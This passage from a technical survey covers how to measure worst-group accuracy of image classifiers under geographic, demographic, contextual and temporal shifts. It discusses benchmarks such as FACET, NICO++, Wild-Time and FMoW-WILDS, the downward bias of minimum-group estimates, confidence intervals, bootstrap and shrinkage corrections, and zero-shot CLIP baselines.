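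Using larger groups is one way to avoid the problem. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) uses iNat-Biomes, a species benchmark grouped by habitat type, and reports worst-group accuracy. However, its validation and test sets are identical, so tuning a method on the validation set also tunes it on the test set.

**People.** Meta released FACET in 2023 to test whether vision models work equally well for different people. It has about 32,000 images of 50,000 people in 52 classes, mostly occupations such as nurse or guitarist. Annotators recorded how each person appeared to them, including gender presentation, age group and skin tone. These labels may differ from how the people would describe themselves.

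The usual FACET score is the difference in recall between two demographic groups within a class. Recall within a class is the same as accuracy on that class's examples, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these recalls and can be computed from the same predictions. The two scores can disagree: if a model finds 20% of both male-presenting and female-presenting nurses, the difference is zero but the worst-group accuracy for these two groups is 20%. FACET averages about 950 people per class, so splitting a class by two or three attributes leaves too few examples. Meta's terms allow FACET to be used only for evaluation, so it suits zero-shot models better than methods that need training images.

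**Context.** NICO++ is the many-class dataset most similar to Waterbirds. Its 60 classes are common objects, plants and animals, each shown in six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water), which makes 360 groups. Unlike the land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds, these contexts overlap. A dog on grass in autumn is also outdoors, so an error in the "autumn" group may have little to do with autumn. CounterAnimal has a simpler contrast, between animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds.

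Small groups are a more serious problem. Bell and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for three methods on NICO++. These equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which are possible averages over three training runs if the worst group had 15 test images. If so, each method got only one more prediction right, across all three runs, than the method ranked below it.

**Time.** Wild-Time, a collection from 2022, contains datasets whose examples have dates. They include yearbook portraits (2 classes), news headlines (11), research papers (172) and satellite images from Functional Map of the World (62). A model trains on earlier periods, and the evaluator reports its average and lowest accuracy over later ones. The satellite dataset overlaps with FMoW-WILDS, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

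A fall in accuracy from one year to the next can come from a change in the mix of images, even if classes have not become harder to recognise. The accuracy of Pouget and colleagues' network fell from 55.5% on the 2016 satellite images to 48.6% on those from 2017, partly because the regional mix changed. Accuracy dropped by nearly 12 points in Europe but rose by six in Asia. The combined share of images from Africa, Oceania and "Other" grew from 11% to 25%, and most of that increase must be African, since Oceania has only 666 images over both years.

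### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

The choice of benchmark matters more because different benchmarks can favour different methods. Bell and colleagues first compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 training methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only a network's last layer, was second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

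The figures don't support one possible explanation, that a benchmark has become so easy that all methods score alike. Average worst-group accuracy over the methods was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Bell and colleagues then proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training should give clearly different accuracies across groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
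- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. They measure this by the standard deviation over methods.
- **Convergent validity:** a benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third criterion needs a definition of "similar". Mutual information between class and attribute won't do, because it ignores the model. If noise completely hid the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the background labels would still predict the class, but no model could exploit them. Bell and colleagues therefore train two models, one in the ordinary way ($M_{\text{ERM}}$) and one that gives examples from small groups more weight ($M_{\text{RW}}$). They compare how well the two predict the true classes $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

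$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

(This $K$ is unrelated to the number of classes.) A high value means that discouraging the model from using the spurious attribute helps the worst group a lot, so the attribute causes much of the task's difficulty. As a check, the team altered Waterbirds and CelebA. $K$ rose when they strengthened the link between class and attribute, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds.

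For each benchmark, they then examined whether its agreement with the others declined as the difference in $K$ grew. They measured convergent validity by the steepness of that decline, which was 0.41 for Waterbirds and 0.34 for CelebA.

Three benchmarks failed. ImageNetBG, which has nine object classes with varied backgrounds, met none of the three criteria. Its group accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a language task, and a set of Asian and European photographs of animals and plants met the first two criteria but not the third. Bell and colleagues had built the animals-and-plants set as a control, expecting the region to be too hard for a model to detect and use. Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, CheXpert, CivilComments, a coloured version of the MNIST digits and a variant of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds all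 passed. Bell and colleagues also treat NICO++ as valid.

The criteria have no fixed thresholds, and some decisions were close. MetaShift passed on discriminative power with a spread of 2.95 points across methods, while ImageNetBG failed with 2.16. Convergent validity also depends on which other benchmarks are compared, and there were only about ten.

For someone with many classes, the pattern in $K$ matters more. Every benchmark with a value of 1 or more has just two classes. NICO++ has a value of −0.47, so giving small groups more weight made predictions for its worst group less accurate. Dollar Street's value is also low. Neither benchmark is mainly a test of spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce the Western bias that Dollar Street reveals, and the same doubt applies to regional gaps in satellite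 images.

They suggest choosing the method that performs best on the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. The alternatives are to pick the method with the highest average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. In a test on eight datasets, the closest-$K$ choice gave worst-group accuracy at least as high as both alternatives on five. For Dollar Street, the closest benchmark was NICO++, and the method chosen this way scored 59.25% in the worst region, compared with 58.65% for the method with the best overall average. This 0.6-point gain is too small to be conclusive, and the result may not apply to zero-shot corrections because all the methods tested involved training.

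### How FMoW-WILDS does on the same criteria

Bell and colleagues did not apply their three criteria to FMoW-WILDS, but published scores allow a rough check of the first two. The dataset clearly meets the first, since the accuracy of Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier has a standard deviation of about 10 points across the five regions, not far below the figure for Waterbirds.

Discriminative power looks much weaker on FMoW-WILDS. The ten trained methods in *Chaos Is a LADDER* scored between 27.0% and 31.5% in the worst region. Their standard deviation was about 1.3 points, compared with 2.16 for ImageNetBG, though four of the ten are versions of the same method, which narrows the range. Repeated runs of a single method varied by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so much of the difference between methods could be chance. FMoW-WILDS may be an example of a benchmark that meets the first criterion but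 fails the second, which Bell and colleagues thought possible but did not find.

More recent training images raised worst-region accuracy by 16 points, so the score can change. The methods more likely score within a narrow range because they do little about this kind of shift. A one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another, while a ten-point lead would be remarkable.

The best benchmark therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

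| Question | Benchmark | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does a land-use classifier work in every world region on newer images? | FMoW-WILDS | Worst-region accuracy on the 22,108 later test images, with all five regional scores |
| Does a model recognise the same object less well in some regions? | GeoDE, or Dollar Street with shared classes | Accuracy by class and region |
| Does accuracy fall in poorer homes? | Dollar Street | Lowest accuracy over income bands, within each region where numbers allow |
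| Will a species classifier work at a new site? | iWildCam | Macro F1, plus accuracy for each camera with at least 50 images |
| Does recognising an occupation depend on who is in the picture? | FACET | Lowest recall over demographic groups, as well as the difference |
| Do unusual surroundings cause errors across many classes? | NICO++ | Worst-group accuracy and the number of test images in that group |
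| Does accuracy fall in later years? | Wild-Time | Accuracy for each period, on a common class mix if possible |
| Does a method reduce reliance on a known spurious background? | Waterbirds, with only two classes | Worst-group accuracy over the four class-background groups |

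## Estimating the worst group's accuracy from limited samples

A benchmark tests each group on a limited sample of images, so a group's measured accuracy can fall above or below its true accuracy by chance. The true accuracy is the share the model would get right given an unlimited supply of similar images. These errors tend to cancel in an average over many groups, but not in a minimum, because a group is more likely to come last when its measured accuracy happens to be too low. Measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) is therefore too low on average.

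The proof is short. Write $A_g$ for the true accuracy of group $g$, $\hat A_g$ for its measured accuracy and $h$ for the group whose true accuracy is lowest. The measured minimum can't exceed $\hat A_h$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat A_g\right]\le \mathbb{E}[\hat A_h]=A_h=\min_g A_g.$$

*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) makes the corresponding argument for the maximum, showing that the largest of several sample averages overestimates the largest true average. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that no estimator of the largest of several unknown means is unbiased in every case, even when the estimate of each mean is unbiased. Reversing the signs gives the same result for the smallest mean.

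### How large the bias is

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in every group, and each group has $n$ test images. The standard error of a group's measured accuracy, its typical distance from the truth, is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$. If the measured accuracies are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum over $G$ groups is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat A_g\right]\approx 0.70-c_G\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{n}},$$

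where $c_G$ is the expected largest value among $G$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five groups, 2.51 for 100 and 2.89 for 310, the number of class-region groups in FMoW-WILDS. With 310 groups of 50 images, the standard error is 6.5 points and the expected minimum is 70 − 2.89 × 6.5, or about 51%. With five groups of 2,000, the standard error is 1.0 point and the expected minimum is about 69%.

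| Number of groups | 50 images each | 200 images each | 2,000 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| 100 | 54% | 62% | 67% |
| 310 | 51% | 61% | 67% |

Going from five groups to 310 of the same size multiplies the bias in the estimated worst-group accuracy by about 2.5, and cutting each group to a quarter of its size doubles the bias. Splitting a fixed test set into more groups also makes each group smaller, so both effects increase the bias.

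The normal approximation works well for 310 groups of 50 images, where an exact binomial calculation gives an expected minimum of 50.5%. It works badly for small groups with high accuracy because the distribution is lopsided. For 310 groups of ten images and a true accuracy of 95%, the approximation gives 75%, but the exact figure is 67%.

The example also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on all groups, which makes the bias as large as possible for a given true minimum and standard error. If accuracy on one group is far below the rest, that group comes last in almost every sample and the bias nearly vanishes. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW-WILDS is an example, because Pouget and colleagues' network scored 22 points lower in Africa than in any other region. The African score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so another region is very unlikely to come last by chance. The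 minimum over class-region groups could still be badly biased for the same predictions.

That standard error assumes that every image is independent, but FMoW contains several images of many sites. If each site had four images and the model got either all four or none of them right, the standard error would double.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the bias on real data. They tested whether automatically written prompts help a language model on its worst group. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, and used the bootstrap to create new test sets by drawing examples from the existing one with replacement. On CivilComments, a set of online comments with eight identity groups, the worst group stayed the worst in 47% of resamples for the median prompt, and the downward bias was 1.3 points. On MultiNLI,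 which has ten genres of text, the worst group stayed the worst in 91% of resamples, and the bias was 0.1 points.

Underestimating the worst group's accuracy makes the gap between groups look too large. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. On average, the measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model's accuracy could therefore appear to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age groups, even if the true variation is the same.

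### Adding classes and styles in Stylized Meta-Album

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built a benchmark in which the evaluator sets the number of groups. They took 12 image datasets with 20 classes each, including birds, aircraft, textures and aerial photographs, and redrew every image in 20 styles, such as clouds, autumn leaves and Chinese art. They used AdaIN, which adjusts the mean and variance of an image's features to match those of a style picture and usually leaves the subject recognisable. Each combination of class and style is a group, which gives 400 groups per dataset and 4,800 in all.

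Each experiment uses K classes and K styles from one dataset, which makes K² groups. Each class has one dominant style in the training set, which keeps only 5% to 20% of the class's images in the other styles. The validation and test sets are balanced across styles, so a model that relies on style will fail on them. All versions of the same original image go into the same split, so a model never trains on a subject that appears in the test set.

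They used this design to compare ways of selecting a model. Researchers usually train with many settings and keep the model with the highest WGA on the validation set. Mussard and colleagues also tried selecting by average accuracy and by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups. The table shows test WGA for SUBG, a method that trains on an equal number of images from every group. Each figure averages 50 runs, five for each of ten random choices of classes and styles.

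| Dataset | K = 2, selected by worst group | K = 4, selected by worst group | K = 8, selected by worst group | K = 8, selected by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 52.6% | 69.4% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 84.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 46.5% | 50.1% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 78.6% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial photographs | 67.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 54.3% | 33.3% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

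WGA fell between K = 4 and K = 8 on all six datasets, but it rose between K = 2 and K = 4 on four of them. WGA depends on the particular classes as well as their number. With 64 groups, selecting by the three worst groups raised test WGA on five datasets, though only the gains for birds and plants were clearly larger than the variation between runs. With 16 groups, it raised test WGA on three datasets and lowered it slightly on the other three.

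Mussard and colleagues attribute the gains to how their software searches for good settings. It uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, and those scores are little help when most are close to zero or very noisy. Even selecting by average accuracy gave a higher test WGA than selecting by worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets at K = 8.

They also estimate the expected minimum as the mean accuracy minus $\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$ standard deviations. For normally distributed accuracies, this overestimates the drop. With 310 groups, the multiplier would be 3.39 instead of 2.89, which would lower the expected minimum in the 70% example from 51% to 48%.

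Sampling error can't explain the whole fall, since a model choosing among eight classes has more ways to be wrong than one choosing between two. Marchenko and Somov isolated the effect of the number of groups by keeping the test examples and predictions fixed. On the whole MultiNLI test set, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original. They then split the same examples into ten random groups and compared the lowest group accuracy instead. The average size of the differences stayed the same, but the confidence intervals widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, and the typical number of significant gains fell to zero.

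*Stylized Meta-Album* also reports that, at K = 12, none of the methods that train without group labels was significantly better than ordinary training on any of eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of examples makes models rely less on style. However, a minimum over 144 groups is so noisy that it could also hide real differences between methods.

Random groups can also help check a single model. For class-region groups, the evaluator can shuffle the region labels among the images of each class, keeping images from the same site together, and recompute the WGA many times. Moving whole sites only roughly preserves each group's size and each class's difficulty, whereas shuffling single images would preserve them exactly. If the real WGA lies well within the range of shuffled scores, it is not evidence that the model does worse in any region.

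### Intervals and minimum group sizes

A confidence interval for each group is the simplest remedy. The Wilson interval is a good choice for accuracies because it behaves sensibly in small groups. For a measured accuracy $\hat A$ on $n$ images, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat A+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. The model in the cow-and-camel example got six of 20 cows on sand right, and its interval runs from 15% to 52%. For a group with five correct predictions out of five, the interval is 57% to 100%.

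The more familiar interval, $\hat A\pm1.96$ standard errors, has zero width when five out of five predictions are correct. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) compared it with the Wilson interval in simulations of AI agents that operate computers. With three attempts per task, the familiar interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so close to 95% of the time.

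The bootstrap doesn't help with very small groups. If all five predictions in a group are correct, they are also all correct in every resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were erratic and often too narrow with fewer than 50 examples and accuracies of 80% or more. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure made them more reliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also found that bootstrap intervals for small groups closely matched the standard ones, including their errors.

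Among 310 intervals at 95% confidence, about 15 will exclude their group's true accuracy, and the lowest-scoring group's interval is especially likely to be one of them. If every group's true accuracy is 70%, the worst of 310 groups will typically have about 25 correct predictions out of 50. Its interval is 37% to 63%, which wrongly rules out 70%. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the corresponding problem in medical trials, where researchers report the subgroup that benefits most. If $m$ subgroups tie for the largest effect, a one-sided bound with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$ holds with probability only $(1-\alpha)^m$. For ten tied subgroups and a 95% bound, that is 60%.

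The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of groups. For 310 groups, $z$ rises from 1.96 to about 3.77, and the interval for 25 correct out of 50 becomes 26% to 74%. If every corrected interval contains its group's true accuracy, the true WGA lies between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. However, an interval about 47 points wide gives little information about how bad the worst group is.

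*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for medical imaging models, combines Wilson intervals with the Holm–Bonferroni correction for significance tests, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. For $m$ tests, Holm–Bonferroni compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The toolbox keeps $m$ small by testing each group against its complement instead of testing every pair of groups.

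It also lets the user set a minimum group size. If a group's accuracy is near 50%, it needs roughly 96 images for an interval of about ten points either way, and 384 for five points. The class-region groups in the FMoW-WILDS test set average 71 images, so even the looser threshold would exclude many of them. A threshold reduces the bias without removing it. If all 310 groups had 100 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the expected minimum would still be about 57%.

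More seriously, Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can remove the people or places that the evaluation was meant to protect. The evaluator should at least set the threshold before seeing any scores and list the excluded groups.

### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues derive a correction for the variance of accuracy between groups, which measures how far the groups differ overall. The measured variance is too large because it contains sampling error as well as real differences. On average, it equals the true variance plus the mean squared standard error of the group accuracies. The correction therefore subtracts an estimate of that error:

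$$\hat V=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g(\hat A_g-\bar A)^2-\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\frac{\hat A_g(1-\hat A_g)}{n_g},$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean of the group accuracies and $n_g$ the number of images in group $g$. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. In the example with 310 groups of 50, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, but both terms are close to 0.0042, so the corrected variance is close to zero. The evaluator would rightly conclude that the data show no real differences between groups.

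Bootstrapping this estimate brings the problem back. Each resample adds new sampling error to the error already in the data, so the correction has to be about twice as large. For a resampled accuracy $\hat A_g^*$, Lum and colleagues replace the subtracted term for each group with

$$\frac{2\hat A_g^*(1-\hat A_g^*)}{n_g}-\frac{\hat A_g^*(1-\hat A_g^*)}{n_g^2}.$$

A simulation tested the corrections on 100 groups of 50 people, with true accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90%. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double correction.

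The method needs only each group's accuracy and size. But it corrects only the variance, not the minimum, so it can show that groups differ but not how low the worst group's accuracy is.

An ordinary bootstrap of the minimum underestimates the worst group's accuracy even more than the measured minimum does, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error. When 310 groups of 50 examples each all have a true accuracy of 70%, the measured minimum averages 51% and the minimum in the resamples averages about 44%. An interval built from those resamples is much too low. The usual bootstrap correction adds the roughly seven-point drop back to the measured minimum, giving about 59%, which is still far below the true 70%.

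The statisticians Guo and He proposed a better bootstrap in 2021 for the best subgroup in a medical trial. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) sets out a version of it, which works for the worst group with the signs reversed. Before taking each resampled minimum, the evaluator adds to every group's accuracy the offset

$$d_g=\left(1-n^{\,r-1/2}\right)\left(\hat A_{\min}-\hat A_g\right),$$

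where $\hat A_{\min}$ is the measured minimum, $n$ is now the total number of test images and $r$ is a setting between 0 and 0.5. This moves the groups close together, so the resamples show how far chance alone pulls the minimum below groups that are nearly tied. Subtracting the average change from the measured minimum gives the corrected estimate. In the 70% example, with $r=1/12$, a value used in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), the result is close to 70%.

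However, the offset also shrinks real differences between groups. If applied with the same $r$ to the five regional scores of Pouget and colleagues' network, the method would raise the estimated worst-region accuracy by about one point, although that score needs almost no correction. The method also relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is less dependable for hundreds of tiny groups.

### Sharing information between groups

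A class-region group with 12 images says little by itself, but the model's accuracy on the same class elsewhere and on other classes in the same region is informative. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use such information to estimate every group at once. For classes and regions, a simple version of their model is

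$$A_{k,r}=\theta_0+\alpha_k+\beta_r+\gamma_{k,r},$$

where $\theta_0$ is a common baseline, $\alpha_k$ the effect of class $k$, $\beta_r$ the effect of region $r$ and $\gamma_{k,r}$ whatever is peculiar to their combination. The fit gives more weight to groups with precise measurements. It also penalises the total size of the effects, a technique called the lasso, so a combination keeps its own term only if the data support it well enough. The evaluator sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit. With no penalty, the method returns the measured accuracies. With a very strong one, it gives every group the same value.

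Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts hospital readmission. They drew samples of 5,000 patients in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. For groups of up to 25 patients, the method's estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw measurements. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and had about the right coverage.

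Two older and simpler methods did about as well on this test. One of them, empirical Bayes, moves each measured accuracy towards the overall mean $\mu$:

$$\tilde A_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}(\hat A_g-\mu).$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and $\sigma_g$ is the group's standard error. Suppose the mean accuracy is 70%, $\tau$ is 5 points, and a group scores 52%. If the group has 50 images, its standard error is about 6.5 points and the estimate of its accuracy becomes 63%. If it has 500 images, the estimate becomes 55%.

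*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of shrinkage with separate effects for each attribute. It needs only the groups' mean scores and sizes and avoids cross-validation, so it suits someone who has a published table of results but not the predictions. It can also use summary figures from other organisations that have tested the same model.

All these methods gain precision by assuming that extreme results in small groups are mostly chance. If a model really fails on African airports and the test set has only ten of them, its estimated accuracy there will be too high. Shrunken estimates also vary less than the true accuracies, so their minimum can be too high. They are best used for deciding which groups need more test images, with the raw accuracy and the number of images shown alongside.

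### Averaging over more than one group

Another option is to use the mean accuracy of the $k$ worst groups, as Mussard and colleagues did to select models. This mean is less affected by a single group scoring low by chance, but it is still biased downward. For 310 groups of 50 examples, each with a true accuracy of 70%, the three lowest measured accuracies average about 53%, only two points above the single lowest.

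Marchenko and Somov tested how well such scores replicate. They split each test set in half 100 times, looked for clear differences between prompts in one half and checked whether those differences had the same sign in the other. On CivilComments, 60% of differences in the minimum kept the same sign, compared with 69% for the mean of the worst quarter of groups and 89% for the mean of all groups. A smoothed minimum that gives some weight to every group reached 87% to 89%, but it ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain mean did, and much of the added stability came from giving the worst group less weight.

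Li and colleagues compute their worst-case score on a fixed share of the data, such as the worst 10%, so adding attributes doesn't reduce the number of images in the score. On the FMoW-WILDS test set, 10% is about 2,200 images.

To estimate the worst-case loss, the evaluator trains the loss-predicting model on one part of the test data and uses it to rank the remaining images. The score is in effect the average observed loss of the worst-ranked 10% of those images. Keeping the two parts separate prevents an image from entering the worst 10% merely because the classifier happened to get it wrong. If the loss-predicting model is poor, however, it will pick the wrong images and the estimated loss will be too low. To measure accuracy instead, the evaluator can count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct prediction as 0.

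The minimum share $\alpha$ should be no larger than the share of the smallest group that matters. Africa has 12% of the later test images, so $\alpha$ can be at most 12% to cover it. Alternatively, the evaluator can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model still meets it.

Li and colleagues also tested the score on four models that each classified between 59% and 61% of older FMoW-WILDS images correctly. A DenseNet had the lowest average loss, but a CLIP model had the lowest loss on the worst subpopulations. On later African images, the CLIP model got 38% right and the other three between 31% and 33%. Choosing by the score would have given the best model for Africa without using any later images, although this is only one comparison of four models.

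### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models tested on the same images will find many of the same ones easy or hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the images on which they disagree. Suppose that, on the 2,593 African images, model B gets 150 right that model A gets wrong, and model A gets 110 right that B gets wrong. B leads by 40 images, or 1.5 points. McNemar's test divides the lead by the square root of the number of disagreements:

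$$\frac{150-110}{\sqrt{150+110}}\approx 2.5.$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give a value of only 1.2. The paired test still assumes that the images are independent, so repeated images of the same site would make the evidence weaker than it looks.

McNemar's test works for a group chosen in advance. WGA needs a bootstrap that finds each model's worst group afresh:

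1. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every test image.
2. Within each group, draw as many images as the group contains, with replacement, and use the same draw for both models. If sites recur, draw whole sites.
3. Compute every group's accuracy for both models, and find each model's own minimum.
4. Subtract one minimum from the other and note which groups were worst.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

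Marchenko and Somov used 4,000 bootstrap resamples, drawn separately for each class within each group. The bootstrap needs no new predictions, but it measures only the uncertainty from the test images, so evaluations of trained models should also include repeated training runs.

Pairing reduces noise, but the downward bias may not cancel. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 60% in one group and 90% in 309 others, while model B has 62% in all 310, so B has the higher true WGA. With 50 images per group, A's measured WGA will average about 60% and B's about 42%, because any of B's groups can score lowest by chance. An evaluator should check how many groups are close to each model's minimum before trusting the difference.

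The worst group can also change because an improvement really lifts one group above another. In Marchenko and Somov's test of toxic-comment detection in six languages, the original prompt scored 72.1% on Amharic, its worst language, and 77.7% on German. An optimised prompt scored 78.2% on Amharic and 74.5% on German. Amharic's 6.1-point gain was significant. WGA rose by only 2.4 points because German was now the worst language, and that rise was not significant. The gain in WGA can never exceed the gain on the group that was originally worst.

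Reporting both gains avoids the confusion. The evaluator should choose the initially worst group from earlier data where possible, because a group chosen for its low score on the test set tends to score higher on the next measurement even if nothing has changed. This effect was small in the Amharic case.

When groups are defined by both class and attribute, raising accuracy on one group may lower it on another. One prompt in the CivilComments test raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people by 22 points but lowered accuracy on toxic ones from 82% to 61%.

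An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best will usually find a gain even if none of them is truly better. The same bootstrap can estimate the size of this chance gain. In each resample, the evaluator subtracts every prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, which centres the results near zero, and records the largest result. The average of these largest results is the gain expected by chance. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group balanced accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance. On MultiNLI, the best of 33 gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance. Across the three datasets, the gain expected by chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set.

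## Measuring a zero-shot model before correction

The uncorrected baseline has to use the same class names, prompts, images and model weights as the corrected model, so a published figure may not be a suitable baseline. Lu and colleagues report a WGA of 31.93% on Waterbirds for uncorrected CLIP ViT-L/14, while Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues report 83.6% in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). Both papers name the same model and dataset, so the most likely cause of the difference is that they used different prompts or class names. If an evaluator took the first figure as the baseline and tested a correction with the second paper's setup, the correction would appear to gain about 50 points even if it did nothing.

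### Setting up the baseline

The evaluator starts with the class names, because the text encoder receives no other information about a class. The evaluator turns labels such as "airport_hangar" into ordinary words and checks that no two classes share a name. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that OpenAI's list of 1,000 ImageNet class names contains "missile" twice and "sunglasses" twice. Identical names have identical embeddings, so the model can't tell those classes apart.

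A name can also be unique but misleading. ImageNet uses "sorrel" for a colour of horse, though most people know it as a plant, and OpenAI's list changes it to "common sorrel horse". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) tested further changes on OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Renaming "coffee maker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on both that class and "espresso machine", whose name stayed the same. The model classified every "canoe" image correctly when the prompt used "kayak" instead, which suggests that many of the photographs were mislabelled.

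Comparing top-1 with top-5 accuracy helps to find such problems. In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), CLIP ranked the right ImageNet class first for 64.2% of images and in the top five for 89.4%. Many of the images with the right class in the top five but not first were missed because of how the classes were named. CLIP ranked "Asian elephant" above the correct "tusker" because only the first name includes the word "elephant", and "balloon" worked better as "hot-air balloon". Class names in FMoW-WILDS are similarly inconsistent, since "airport hangar" and "airport terminal" include the word "airport" but "runway" and "helipad" don't. The evaluator should settle the names on validation images, before seeing any test scores.

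Each name then goes into one or more templates. "A photo of a pear" suits ordinary photographs. For satellite images, Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval*, use "An aerial image of" followed by the class name. The usual procedure for photographs, which Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) describe in *Embracing Diversity*, fills 80 templates for each class and averages their embeddings. With $P$ templates and text embeddings of length one, the vector for class $k$ is

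$$w_k=\frac{\bar t_k}{\lVert\bar t_k\rVert},\qquad \bar t_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi_T(t_{k,p}).$$

Dividing by $\lVert\bar t_k\rVert$ matters because the average is shorter when the prompt embeddings differ more in direction. If 80 prompts have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for another, the two averages have lengths of 0.95 and 0.90. Without rescaling, the second class would lose about 6% of its score relative to the first on every image.

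Prompt wording can affect the worst classes more than the average. In one test in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 60.7% overall with bare class names, and its 50 worst classes averaged 10.6%. With a set of averaged prompts, those figures rose to 63.8% and 18.7%, but the five worst classes stayed at 0%. If the model never recognises a class, that class scores 0% in every region, so WGA over class-region groups is 0% whether or not region has any effect.

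Image resolution should match the model's input size. FMoW-WILDS images are 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them for a model that takes 512-pixel inputs adds no detail. A score on the larger original images belongs in a separate comparison.

The evaluator then fills in one row for each region, each region-year pair, each class and each class-region group.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Number of images and of distinct sites | Shows how precise the accuracy can be |
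| Accuracy, with a Wilson interval | Gives the baseline itself |
| For regions, accuracy on a common class mix | Separates recognition from class mix |
| Top-5 accuracy | Reveals confusion between similar or badly named classes |
| Most frequent wrong class and its share of the errors | Shows whether errors lean towards a class associated with the region |

Saving the prediction for every image makes paired comparisons possible later.

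### When every group scores badly

Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of schools in both Europe and Africa. Changing the class name from "school" to the vaguer "educational institution" might lower accuracy to 45% in both. If the model instead misclassified more African schools as houses, accuracy might stay at 70% in Europe but fall to 45% in Africa. Worst-group accuracy is 45% in both cases, but a better class name would fix the first case, and only the second involves a spurious attribute.

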